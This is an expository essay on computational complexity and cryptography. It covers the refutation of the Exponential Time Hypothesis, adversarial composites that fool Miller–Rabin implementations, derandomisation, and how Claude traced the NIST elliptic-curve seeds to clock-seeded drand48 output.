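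*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, shows that the field's methods are hard to avoid. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues study the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that extends NP, and ask whether these problems must all be easy on every input if they are all easy on average. They prove that a yes answer is equivalent to a statement about a randomised version of K^t, relative to problems in the hierarchy. The statement is that a fast program that separates simple strings from complex ones by a coarse standard would yield a fast program that does so by a finer one. Under both standards, a string counts as complex only if it has no short program even with a time limit larger than t. The coarse standard allows a much larger limit, such as t², while the finer one adds only a fixed power of n to t. They also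 show that a large class of standard proof methods cannot establish the statement.

Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, groups Liu and Pass's theorem with two similar theorems. One relates a variant of K^t to the size of the smallest circuit that computes a function. The other uses a single interactive problem to characterise both one-way functions and key agreement, in which two people establish a shared secret over a public line. Monroe suggests one principle lies behind all three, but this is so far a research programme.

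Quantum cryptography may be possible even if one-way functions don't exist. The quantum counterpart of a one-way function is the one-way puzzle, a problem that a quantum computer can generate together with its solution but cannot solve from the problem alone. Saberikamarposhti (2026) proves in *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* that such puzzles exist if and only if a quantum version of K^t is hard to estimate on average. The proof requires a time limit of about 2^(n/2) steps. Whether a polynomial limit would suffice, as in Liu and Pass's theorem, depends on a conjecture.

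### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each joining at most three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0.

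OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic published another soon afterwards. As Lance Fortnow explains on a blog about complexity theory, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm handles n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent is o(n), meaning that it grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and also counts the solutions. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the exponent falls to O(n/√log n). *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) starts from this bound. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler proof.

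This has a direct consequence for one-way functions. Suppose that a circuit with cn gates computes f on inputs of n bits, and that an attacker who knows the circuit wants to find an x with f(x) = y. The attacker can write the problem as a 3-SAT formula with one variable for each input bit and one for each gate. A few clauses make each gate's variable take the correct value. For a gate z that computes "u or v", for example, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use the three clauses

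(not u or z), (not v or z), (u or v or not z).

Further clauses of one variable each fix the circuit's output to y. The formula has (c + 1)n variables and at most a fixed multiple of n clauses, and its solutions correspond exactly to the inputs x with f(x) = y. The new algorithm decides in 2^O(n/√log n) steps whether a solution exists. To find one, the attacker adds a clause that sets the first bit of x to 0 and runs the algorithm again. If there is still a solution, the bit stays 0, and otherwise it must be 1. Repeating this for the other bits takes n runs in all, so the total time is still 2^o(n).

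So no function with linear-size circuits can be exponentially secure, where exponential security means that every attack takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above 0. The same is true of generators with linear-size circuits, since an attacker can search for the seed in the same way. The result applies to some serious candidates, such as a function Goldreich proposed in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, give a similar translation for circuits whose "and" and "or" gates can have any number of inputs. It turns a circuit with n inputs and g gates into two formulas with at most n + 3g variables each. The difference between the formulas' numbers of solutions is the number of input strings for which the circuit outputs 1.

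For slightly larger circuits, with n log n gates, the exponent in the algorithms' running time is about n√log n, which makes them slower than trying all 2^n inputs. Even for linear-size circuits, the gain is small. Ignoring constant factors, the exponent shrinks by a factor of √log n, which reaches 10 only when n is 2^100. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) describes the algorithms as unlikely to be practical.

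By definition, a cryptographic generator only has to resist polynomial-time attacks, and 2^(n/√log n) grows faster than any polynomial. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this claim. But the Satisfiability Hypothesis concerns the hardest formulas, so even a proof of it would not show that one-way functions exist.

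Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives no new results for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. One of his examples is Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. The best algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) steps. Cryptographers have proposed one-way functions based on this problem too.

The refutation does speed up the computation of K^t when t is a fixed multiple of n. A nondeterministic machine could guess a program, run it for t steps and compare its output with x, all in time proportional to n. Fortnow reports that an ordinary multitape Turing machine can now simulate T steps of any nondeterministic one in 2^o(T) steps. If t counts the steps of a fixed universal multitape machine, K^t can therefore be found in 2^o(n) steps, whereas trying every program takes about 2^n. By Liu and Pass's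 theorem, breaking all one-way functions would require a program that computes K^t in polynomial time, though it would only have to be right for most strings.

Researchers continue to attack particular candidate one-way functions. A preprint of 24 November 2026 presents a deterministic algorithm for discrete logarithms that runs in subexponential time. The engineer Satoru Kanno discusses it in a Japanese blog post, *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), referring to a widely used signature scheme. A subexponential algorithm may force users to choose longer keys, but it does not by itself show that a function is not one-way.

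## Testing for primes without coin flips

A cipher needs a random seed because it needs a secret. The need for chance is less obvious in testing whether a number is prime, since the answer never changes. Programs that find large primes for cryptography usually pick a random odd number of several hundred digits, test it, and pick another if it is composite. Trial division would take longer than the age of the universe on such numbers, so the programs usually use a faster test that has a small probability of error. The proof that this probability is small assumes that the program chooses certain numbers used in the test at random.

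### The Miller–Rabin test

By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime, a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, for every a from 1 to n − 1. A single exception proves that n is composite. But for some composites, called Carmichael numbers, the only exceptions are numbers that share a factor with n. The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 · 11 · 17.

The Miller–Rabin test also checks how the power reaches 1. Modulo a prime n, only 1 and −1 (the same as n − 1) square to 1. The test writes n − 1 as 2^e · d with d odd, computes a^d modulo n, and squares the result e − 1 times, which gives e numbers including a^d. If n is prime, either a^d is 1 or one of these e numbers is −1. If neither happens, n is composite, and the base a is a witness to this.

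For 561, n − 1 is 560 = 2^4 · 35. With base 2, working modulo 561, 2^10 is 463 and 2^20 is 67. Then 2^30 = 67 · 463 gives 166, and 2^35 = 32 · 166 gives 263. Squaring three times produces

263, 166, 67, 1.

The first number isn't 1 and none of them is 560, so 561 is composite. The square of 67 is 1 modulo 561, which would be impossible modulo a prime. As in the Blum–Blum–Shub example, the extra square root reveals a factor, since 67 − 1 = 66 and 561 share the factor 33.

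Some bases let a composite number pass. With base 50 the first number is 560, so 561 passes, as it does with ten of the 560 possible bases. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general bound, due to Louis Monier and Michael Rabin: any odd composite n except 9 passes with at most a quarter of the bases that share no factor with n. The probability that such an n passes with t independent random bases is therefore at most (1/4)^t, or 2^−80 for forty bases.

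The number n = 8911 = 7 · 19 · 67 reaches the bound. Since n − 1 = 2 · 4455, the test computes only a^4455. For an odd prime p that does not divide a, a^((p−1)/2) is 1 modulo p if a is a square modulo p, and −1 if it is not. For 7, 19 and 67, the exponent (p−1)/2 is 3, 9 and 33. Since 4455 is an odd multiple of each, a^4455 is also 1 or −1 modulo each prime, by the same rule. The number passes if all three signs agree. Among bases coprime to 8911, the eight possible patterns of signs are equally common and two of them pass, so 8911 passes for a quarter of these bases. For example, 3 is not a square modulo any of the three primes, so 8911 passes with base 3. But 2 is a square modulo 7 and not modulo 19, so base 2 is a witness.

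### Lists that replace the coin

For small numbers, the Miller–Rabin test makes no errors if it uses a suitable fixed list of bases. The smallest composite that passes with base 2 is 2047 = 23 · 89, and the smallest that passes with both 2 and 3 is 1,373,653. Jonathan Sorenson and Jonathan Webster showed by computer search that the twelve primes up to 37 are enough for every number below about 3.18 × 10^23. This range includes every 64-bit number, but cryptographic primes are far larger.

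Gary Miller's original test, from 1976, handled numbers of any size without random choices by trying every base up to a limit, which Eric Bach later reduced to 2(ln n)² for a number n. For a 1,024-bit number, this limit is about a million, but only the roughly 79,000 prime bases need to be tried. Miller's proof assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and Rabin introduced random bases to avoid that assumption.

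The number 8911 shows why Miller's test needs the hypothesis. Give a prime the weight +1 if it is a square modulo both 7 and 19 or modulo neither, and −1 if it is a square modulo only one of them. Every prime with weight −1 is a witness. A similar weighting exists for a large composite even when nobody knows its factors, and Miller's test works if some prime below the limit has a weight other than +1. The test could fail on a composite for which every prime below the limit has weight +1.

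Mathematicians call such a weighting a Dirichlet character. Each character has an L-function, the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … with every term multiplied by its weight. Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros of these functions with real part between 0 and 1 have real part 1/2, which implies that the different weights appear fairly early among the primes. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis covers only the zeta function, in which every weight is 1. It constrains how many primes there are up to a given size, but not how they divide between +1 and −1, so it can't rule out the dangerous case.

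Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved both hypotheses in November 2026. Their proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks, as did a version of about 76,000 lines that followed five days later. The generalised hypothesis has several forms, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, specifies that the theorem covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Axiom Math (2026), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, has since settled part of a wider form. Miller's test needs only the Dirichlet case, so it is now correct for all numbers without unproved assumptions.

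In practice this changes little, because nobody will replace forty random bases with 79,000 fixed ones. Sophie Schmieg writes in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography.

In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that needs neither random choices nor an unproven hypothesis. It is based on a polynomial identity: if n is prime, (X + 1)^n equals X^n + 1 once every coefficient is reduced modulo n. When n is 5, the coefficients between the first and last are 5, 10, 10 and 5, which all reduce to 0. When n is 4, they are 4, 6 and 4, and the 6 reduces to 2. The identity fails for every composite n, but checking it directly means computing n + 1 coefficients. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena treat X^r as 1 for a suitable small r, which leaves only r coefficients, and repeat the check with X + 2, X +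 3 and so on. They proved that, after some easy preliminary checks, a limited number of these is enough to determine whether n is prime.

The running time is polynomial, but in the published version both r and the number of checks exceed (log n)². For a 1,024-bit number, that means more than a million checks, each on polynomials with more than a million coefficients. Later versions are faster, though still much slower than Miller–Rabin. Recognising primes therefore doesn't require randomness, but randomness greatly reduces the computation.

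### Composites made to order

Programs that run the Miller–Rabin test mostly take their bases from a pseudo-random generator. This works as well as true randomness as long as the number being tested is chosen independently of the generator. Albrecht and colleagues asked what happens if an opponent chooses the number, as can happen in Diffie–Hellman key agreement, where a server may supply the prime. If a supplied "prime" is secretly composite, the supplier may be able to work out the shared secret.

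GNU GMP, a widely used library for large-number arithmetic, chose its bases with the Mersenne Twister. In version 6.1.2, which Albrecht and colleagues examined, each call to the test started the generator in the same state, which the caller could not change, so anyone could predict which bases GMP would use for a given n. Its documentation put the error probability below (1/4)^t for t rounds and recommended 15 to 50 rounds.

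The attack uses composites of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1), where x is odd and both factors are prime. Such a number passes the test with nearly a quarter of all bases, so about one in a billion (4^15) should pass all fifteen of GMP's rounds. A plain search would have taken around 2^47 trials, mostly because both factors are rarely prime. Albrecht and colleagues instead took x = kM + 189, where M is the product of the primes up to 349. Neither factor is then divisible by any of those primes, which makes it about 25 times as likely that both are prime. The 189 also makes the number pass a preliminary Fermat test. After 33,885 hours of processor time, spread over 872 cores, they found a 1,024-bit composite that GMP always reported as prime at fifteen rounds.

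The failure occurred because the number being tested was no longer independent of the bases. The Mersenne Twister's known defects played no part, and the estimate of one in a billion already assumes that its bases behave like random ones. A cipher with a published key would have been just as vulnerable. No statistical test of the bases could have revealed the problem, because there was nothing wrong with the bases themselves.

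Libraries with a short list of fixed bases were easier to fool. François Arnault's method builds numbers with three prime factors that, like 8911, pass with a base if the base's three signs agree. By the law of quadratic reciprocity, whether a small prime q is a square modulo p depends only on the remainder of p after division by 4q. An attacker can therefore choose remainders for the three factors that make the signs agree for every base on the list, then look for primes with those remainders. The JavaScript library JSBN picked its bases at random from the 168 primes below 1,000. Albrecht and colleagues built a composite of 4,279 bits that passes with all 168, so JSBN accepts it whichever bases it picks and however many it uses. LibTomMath worked through a list of 256 primes, and a composite of 7,023 bits passes with every one.

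OpenSSL's bases were unpredictable, but there were too few of them. By default it used two for a 2,048-bit number. Two are enough if the number is random, because most large composites have very few misleading bases, and OpenSSL's documentation gave an error probability below 2^−80 for random numbers. But a composite of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1) passed with probability 1/16, the highest an opponent can achieve against two random bases. Against GMP, an opponent's composite always passed. It seems that a short test needs chance in either the number or the bases. Predictable bases are safe for a random number but not for one chosen to defeat them, while random bases give a known error bound for any number.

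A cryptographic generator with a fresh, secret seed is a good enough source of bases. If a fast opponent could find composites that passed noticeably more often with the generator's bases than with truly random ones, the opponent and the test together could distinguish the generator's output from truly random bits.

By the time Albrecht and colleagues published, WolfSSL had switched from fixed to pseudo-random bases and Botan had added more rounds, but GMP had changed nothing. In 2020, GMP 6.2 adopted the Baillie–PSW test, which Albrecht and colleagues had recommended. This test makes no random choices. It combines one Miller–Rabin round, using base 2, with a Lucas test, which is based on sequences similar to the Fibonacci numbers. No composite below 2^64 passes it, and nobody has found a larger one that does, although Carl Pomerance has given an informal argument that infinitely many exist.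 In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson proposed a test that uses at least 64 random bases, which keeps the error probability to at most 2^−128 for every input. OpenSSL adopted it for version 3.0.

Baillie–PSW is safe only as long as nobody finds a counterexample. The random test has a proof, but it depends on a good seed. Running both takes little computation and protects against either failure.

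### A list that works for every number

An opponent who knows the bases can exploit them only if some composite passes the test with all of them. Suppose we draw 512 very long random numbers and, for each n, use their remainders modulo n as bases. A given composite passes with probability at most about 4^−512, or 2^−1024. There are only 2^1022 odd numbers with exactly 1,024 bits, so the probability that any composite among them passes is at most about 1/4. At least about three in four such lists therefore give the right answer for every number of this length, and publishing one of those lists would not help an opponent.

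Nobody knows a practical way to check whether a given list is good. Mathematicians have proved that Miller's list of 79,000 primes is good, but it is over 150 times as long.

In 1978 Leonard Adleman applied this counting argument to randomised algorithms in general. BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm with coin flips answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as we like. Once it is below 2^−n, some fixed record of coin flips gives the right answer for all inputs of n bits. The argument shows that such records exist, but not how to find one. Full derandomisation would mean that every problem in BPP also has a polynomial-time algorithm without coin flips, that is, P = BPP.

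A generator with a very short seed would be enough to remove the coin flips. If the seed has c log n bits, there are only n^c seeds, so a program can run the algorithm once with the output for each seed and take the majority answer. No seed has to be chosen at random or kept secret. But the generator must satisfy a stricter condition than a cryptographic generator does, because the majority has to be right for every input, including inputs that no fast program could find. A small circuit can have such an input built into it, so the generator's output must be indistinguishable from random bits to every small circuit.

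Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that such a generator exists if some problem is hard enough. A program must be able to solve the problem in 2^(cm) steps on inputs of m bits, for some constant c. There must also be a fixed ε above 0 such that, for all large m, no circuit with fewer than 2^(εm) gates can solve it. If such a problem exists, then P = BPP.

The construction builds on earlier work by Noam Nisan and Wigderson. To replace N coin flips, it applies a hard function f to different selections of m bits from the seed, where m is a fixed multiple of log N:

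1. Fix N sets of m positions in the seed, chosen so that any two sets have at most about log N positions in common.
2. For each set, read the seed's bits at those positions and output the value of f.

If a small circuit could tell the output from coin flips, then by Yao's argument another small circuit could predict some output bit from the earlier ones. Once the seed bits that this output bit does not use are fixed, each earlier bit depends on at most log N of the remaining seed bits, so a table of about N entries can hold its values. The predictor and these tables together form a small circuit that computes f correctly on noticeably more than half of its inputs. Nisan and Wigderson had to assume that no such circuit exists. Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed how to turn a function that every small circuit gets wrong on at least one input into a function that no small circuit computes correctly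 on much more than half of its inputs.

This generator must take longer to run than the tests it fools, because a test with enough time to compute f could check the output bits. That makes it unsuitable for cryptography, where attackers choose how long to run their attack and a generator has to withstand tests far slower than itself. It can still work for derandomization, because the algorithm's running time is known in advance. If the algorithm takes n² steps, a generator that takes n^5 steps can safely use a function too hard to compute in n² steps. A slow test that tries every seed could still tell the output from random bits, but the algorithm doesn't have enough time to run that test.

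Replacing the coin flips this way makes the program much slower. With a seed of 3 log n bits and an input of 1,000 bits, it must run the algorithm about a billion times, once for each seed. By the bound for generators, each output has a Kolmogorov complexity of only O(log N). These outputs are among the most compressible substitutes for random bits yet proposed, but averaged over all of them, the results of any algorithm within the time limit would be nearly the same as with real coin flips.

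Pudlák (2018), in *Randomness, pseudorandomness and models of arithmetic*, builds a similar imbalance into a definition for infinite sequences. He calls a sequence of 1s and −1s pseudo-random if no polynomial-time function is correlated with it. Computing its terms may take longer than polynomial time, but a fast program must be able to check each term given a suitable hint. One candidate is the Liouville function, which is 1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

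### Whether P equals BPP

Nobody appears to have proved P = BPP as of early December 2026, and the lower bound that Impagliazzo and Wigderson need is also unproved. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Lance Fortnow counts the circuit bounds needed for full derandomization among assumptions that are "quite strong" and not certain to be true. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out 3-SAT as the hard problem, but any problem solvable in 2^(cm) steps is a candidate under the theorem. One example is deciding whether a given program halts within T steps, where T is written in binary, which the new algorithms do not speed up.

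P = BPP would also hold if P equalled NP, which would mean that hard problems are rarer than most researchers believe. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) recalls an argument by Clemens Lautemann, which starts with an algorithm whose error probability is below 2^−n. If the right answer is yes, the set of coin-flip records that lead the algorithm to answer yes contains nearly all records, and a few shifted copies of it (made by XORing every record with a fixed string) cover all possible records. If the right answer is no, the set is too small for its shifted copies to cover them. A BPP question therefore becomes a question about whether suitable shifts exist, which a fast program could answer without coin flips if P equalled NP. P = BPP also holds if some exponential-time problem is as hard as Impagliazzo and Wigderson require. These two cases don't exhaust the possibilities,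 but they make it hard to describe a plausible world in which coin flips matter.

Fortnow reports in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P versus NP is also still open. Researchers still state results conditionally. In *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026), Goldberg, Hu and colleagues discuss a version of Kolmogorov complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. They note that "under plausible derandomization assumptions" coin flips hardly shorten the description of a string in this version.

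The question is settled for algorithms with very little memory. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists a full derandomization of logarithmic space among the results that OpenAI released in October 2026, and a Lean proof followed. A deterministic algorithm can replace any randomized one whose working memory is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, using at most a constant factor more memory. The theorem does not cover the Miller–Rabin test, which has to store numbers as long as its input.

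## The elliptic-curve seeds whose short description was found after 26 years

An opponent who chooses the number under test can defeat a primality test with predictable bases. Similarly, whoever picks the constants in a published standard might know of a weakness that nobody else does. In 2000 NIST, the US standards institute, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve came with a 160-bit number, called its seed, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explaining its origin. The seeds looked patternless for 26 years, until an AI model found a short program that prints them.

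### What a seed does in the standard

The curves at the centre of the dispute have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a fixed prime. A simple rule combines any two points of the curve into a third. A signer's private key is a number k, and the public key is the point that results from adding a published base point to itself k times. Computing the public key is easy, but recovering k from it is a discrete logarithm problem. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, experts thought this problem hard for nearly all values of b, but in principle someone could engineer a value that makes it easy.

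The standard therefore does not let a designer write down b directly. The designer takes a 160-bit seed, scrambles it with the hash function SHA-1 and derives b from the result, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the number of points on the curve is not prime, the designer discards the seed and tries another. For the widely used curve P-256, the seed is, in hexadecimal,

C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90.

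Hashing prevents a designer from starting with a weak b and working back to a seed, but the designer could still try a great many seeds and keep one that happens to give a weak curve. Arcieri (2013), in *Seed values for NIST curves*, relayed this objection to a cryptography mailing list. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) estimates the resources such sabotage would require. In its model, an authority named Jerry publishes a curve with supporting data, and the public accepts the curve if the data pass a check. With the NIST seeds, one of its examples of such data, the public can verify that b came from the seed but not how Jerry obtained the seed.

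The suspicion also had a precedent in Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator in another NIST standard that used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Whoever created the points could know how many times to add one to itself to reach the other, and could use that number to predict the generator's later output from a short stretch of earlier output. Cryptographers widely regard this as an NSA backdoor.

### The forgotten phrase

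In 2014 Daniel Bernstein, who had designed a rival curve, asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the seeds had come from. Solinas said he had hashed a humorous English message but could no longer remember its exact wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched. In *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, Weis (2019) asked NIST for any documents about the choice of seeds. Solinas died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

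Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, acknowledged that finding a phrase behind the seeds would not completely rule out a deliberate choice, but many people expected one to settle the matter. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that nobody serious would worry about the seeds again once somebody found an intelligible sentence behind them. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reposted a similar prediction, but a reader replied that Solinas could have hashed many sentences and kept the one with the most useful result. This objection has some merit, because a vocabulary of 2,000 common words gives about 2^44 four-word strings, and even if few of them make sense, longer sentences would supply many more candidates.

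### From leading zeros to a date

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's model Claude. The employee did not mention the phrase, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). Claude instead tested the idea that a 1990s program would have called one of the random number generators in the C standard library. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) retells the steps.

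The first clue had been in plain view since 2000. NIST had also published five curves over binary fields, a different number system, and the seed for one of them, B-233, is

74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3.

Each of the five groups is a 32-bit word whose first hexadecimal digit is below 8, so its top bit is 0. A random seed has five such words with probability 1/32. Four of the ten NIST seeds do, and the chance of at least four in ten is 1 in 5,810. This is weak evidence on its own, because anyone who checks thousands of patterns can expect a coincidence of this size. But the pattern fits the C function lrand48, which returns 31-bit numbers.

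The functions lrand48 and drand48 belong to one generator, the DRAND48 that did well in Coddington's magnet simulations. Its state x is a 48-bit number, and each call replaces it by

25214903917 · x + 11 (mod 2^48).

The function drand48 returns the new state as a fraction between 0 and 1, while lrand48 returns its top 31 bits. One complete output of lrand48 therefore leaves only 17 bits of the state unknown. A program can try all 131,072 possibilities for those bits and keep whichever predicts the next output.

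P-256 and the other four NIST curves over prime fields took a little more work, because their seeds contain only one byte from each of 20 successive draws. Claude recovered the states with the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding small whole-number solutions to linear equations. A state that fits is very unlikely to exist by accident, because each of the 2^48 states gives one 160-bit string, and a random 160-bit string therefore has at most a 2^−112 chance of matching any of them.

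The recurrence can also be run backwards, because an odd multiplier has an inverse modulo 2^48. The function that starts the generator, srand48, puts the caller's 32-bit starting value at the top of the state and the fixed number 13070 in the low 16 bits. A state that ends in 13070 is not by itself proof that srand48 set it, because the low 16 bits cycle through all 65,536 values. But the starting values turned out to be clock readings. Computers commonly store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and read this way, the values for all ten prime-field seeds (five from NIST and five from an earlier banking standard, ANSI X9.62) fell between May 1997 and April 1998. Only about one 32-bit number in 68 corresponds to a moment in 1997 or 1998.

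Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure independently and reproduced the seeds. The original program started the generator from the clock, drew 20 bytes, tested them as a seed, and drew another 20 if they failed. For the NIST curves over prime fields, the results are:

| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Candidate number |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139 |
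| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026 |

Claude had needed less than half an hour. The Anthropic team gave the prize to the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt.

### Thirty-seven bits for 160

The P-256 seed is candidate 1,842 from srand48(871696354). Specifying one of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 takes 26 bits, and specifying a candidate number up to 2,048 takes 11. Anyone who has the procedure can therefore describe the 160-bit seed in 37 bits.

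Kolmogorov complexity also includes the length of the procedure, which makes up most of the total for a string this short. A bare Python version takes about 110 characters, or nearly 900 bits, so copying out the seed would be shorter. The discovery therefore does not show that the P-256 seed, taken alone, has a complexity below 160 bits. At this length, the complexity also depends heavily on the programming language.

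Several seeds can share one program. For all five curves in the table, 13 bits are enough for each candidate number, which gives

5 × 160 = 800 bits, against 5 × (26 + 13) = 195 bits plus one program.

The description saves space if the program takes less than 605 bits, or about 75 characters. The Python version is too long for that, though one in a terser language might be short enough. The five ANSI seeds came from the same procedure. With them included, the seeds take 1,600 bits to write out, while the description takes 390 bits plus the program. That total is a little under 1,300 bits with the Python version, which is shorter than the seeds themselves.

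Yet one seed is convincing on its own, because Shen's rule for rejecting a hypothesis measures simplicity relative to what people already knew, and C programmers were using drand48 well before August 1997. Suppose, generously, that there were a million natural ways to make a seed from the output of some standard generator. Choosing one takes 20 bits, and the time and candidate number take at most 39. That makes at most 2^59 descriptions, so the chance that any of them produces a random 160-bit string is at most 2^−101.

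### Nobody had tried the right program

No computation can approximate K from below, but an upper bound can turn up at any time. The failed guesses by Solinas and the bounty competitors showed only that those particular sentences did not work. Valsorda had given competitors a list of about 12,000 numbers close to the seeds, in case Solinas had hashed a phrase once and then counted upwards from the result. The failures were not evidence that the seeds lacked a short description, or that the NSA had something to hide.

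The main obstacle was guessing the procedure, not computing power. Someone who had guessed it could have run it from every second of 1997 and 1998, as far as the 7,026th candidate each time, without using the LLL algorithm. That takes about 9 × 10^12 steps of the generator, or a few hours on one modern processor. Cook describes the search as largely brute force, with some cleverness in thinking of possibilities to check, and adds that even this is a sort of brute force at a higher level. That may be true, but experts had known the seeds for decades, and most of them looked in the wrong family of programs because of the story about the phrase. Statistical tests would not have helped much, since 160 bits are too few to reveal anything but a gross defect.

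### Thirty bits of freedom

The clock was more reassuring than a phrase would have been, because it left a designer fewer choices. Valsorda assumes a dishonest designer could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting value, which is 26 bits of choice, and any of the first 16 usable curves that follow, which is another 4. (In the runs that Valsorda reproduced, only about one candidate number in a thousand gave a usable curve, so most candidates were never real options.) The total is "barely 30 bits of freedom". With 2^30 curves to choose from, a designer can expect to find a weak one only if at least one curve in about a billion is weak.

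The best-developed suspicion depended on far more freedom than that. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a technique that could have used 70 bits of freedom in the seed to hit a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules this technique out. The designer might also have chosen among procedures, such as a different generator or byte arrangement, but a thousand such variants would add only 10 bits. This makes a successful search very implausible, though, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, it does not prove mathematically that nobody sought a hidden property.

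Better randomness would have made the seeds less trustworthy. If Solinas had tossed a coin 160 times for each curve, the seeds would almost certainly have been incompressible, and nobody could have checked that he had not made a trillion sets of tosses and kept the one he liked. Starting a generator from the clock would be unsafe for a secret key, because an attacker could try every second. But the curve seeds were never secret, and they only had to be numbers that nobody had picked for a purpose. The small range of possible starting times helps here, because it limits how many seeds the designer could have chosen from.

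A short description is evidence of this kind only if the designer had few equally natural descriptions to choose from, so it helps that the seeds came from such a dull procedure. The reader who objected to the phrase on Schneier's blog mentioned a similar worry about famous constants, since someone who uses π could perhaps have used π/4, 1/π or e instead.

### What is still unexplained

The program rejected any curve whose number of points, written in binary, was longer than p, a rule that the standard does not contain. In the reproduced runs, 21 candidates satisfy every known condition, but only ten of them appeared in a standard. Candidate 876 in the P-256 run would have worked, for example, and the P-224 run passed over three usable curves. Valsorda found no explanation that fits well, but suggests that the routine for checking candidates may have drawn numbers from the same generator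 and so skipped some, or that a bug may have given the wrong answer half the time. According to Owen, Anthropic argues that too few candidates were skipped for deliberate selection of weak curves to be plausible. This seems clearly right for P-256, because taking the second usable curve instead of the first is a choice of only one bit.

The seed for the binary-field curve B-163 still has no known short description. The clock readings for the other four binary-field seeds correspond to February 1984, or to 17 April 1998 if doubled. The program may have halved the time. Claude also traced the base points of P-192 and five other curves to the generator in FreeLIP, a library for large-number arithmetic, but the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 remain unexplained.

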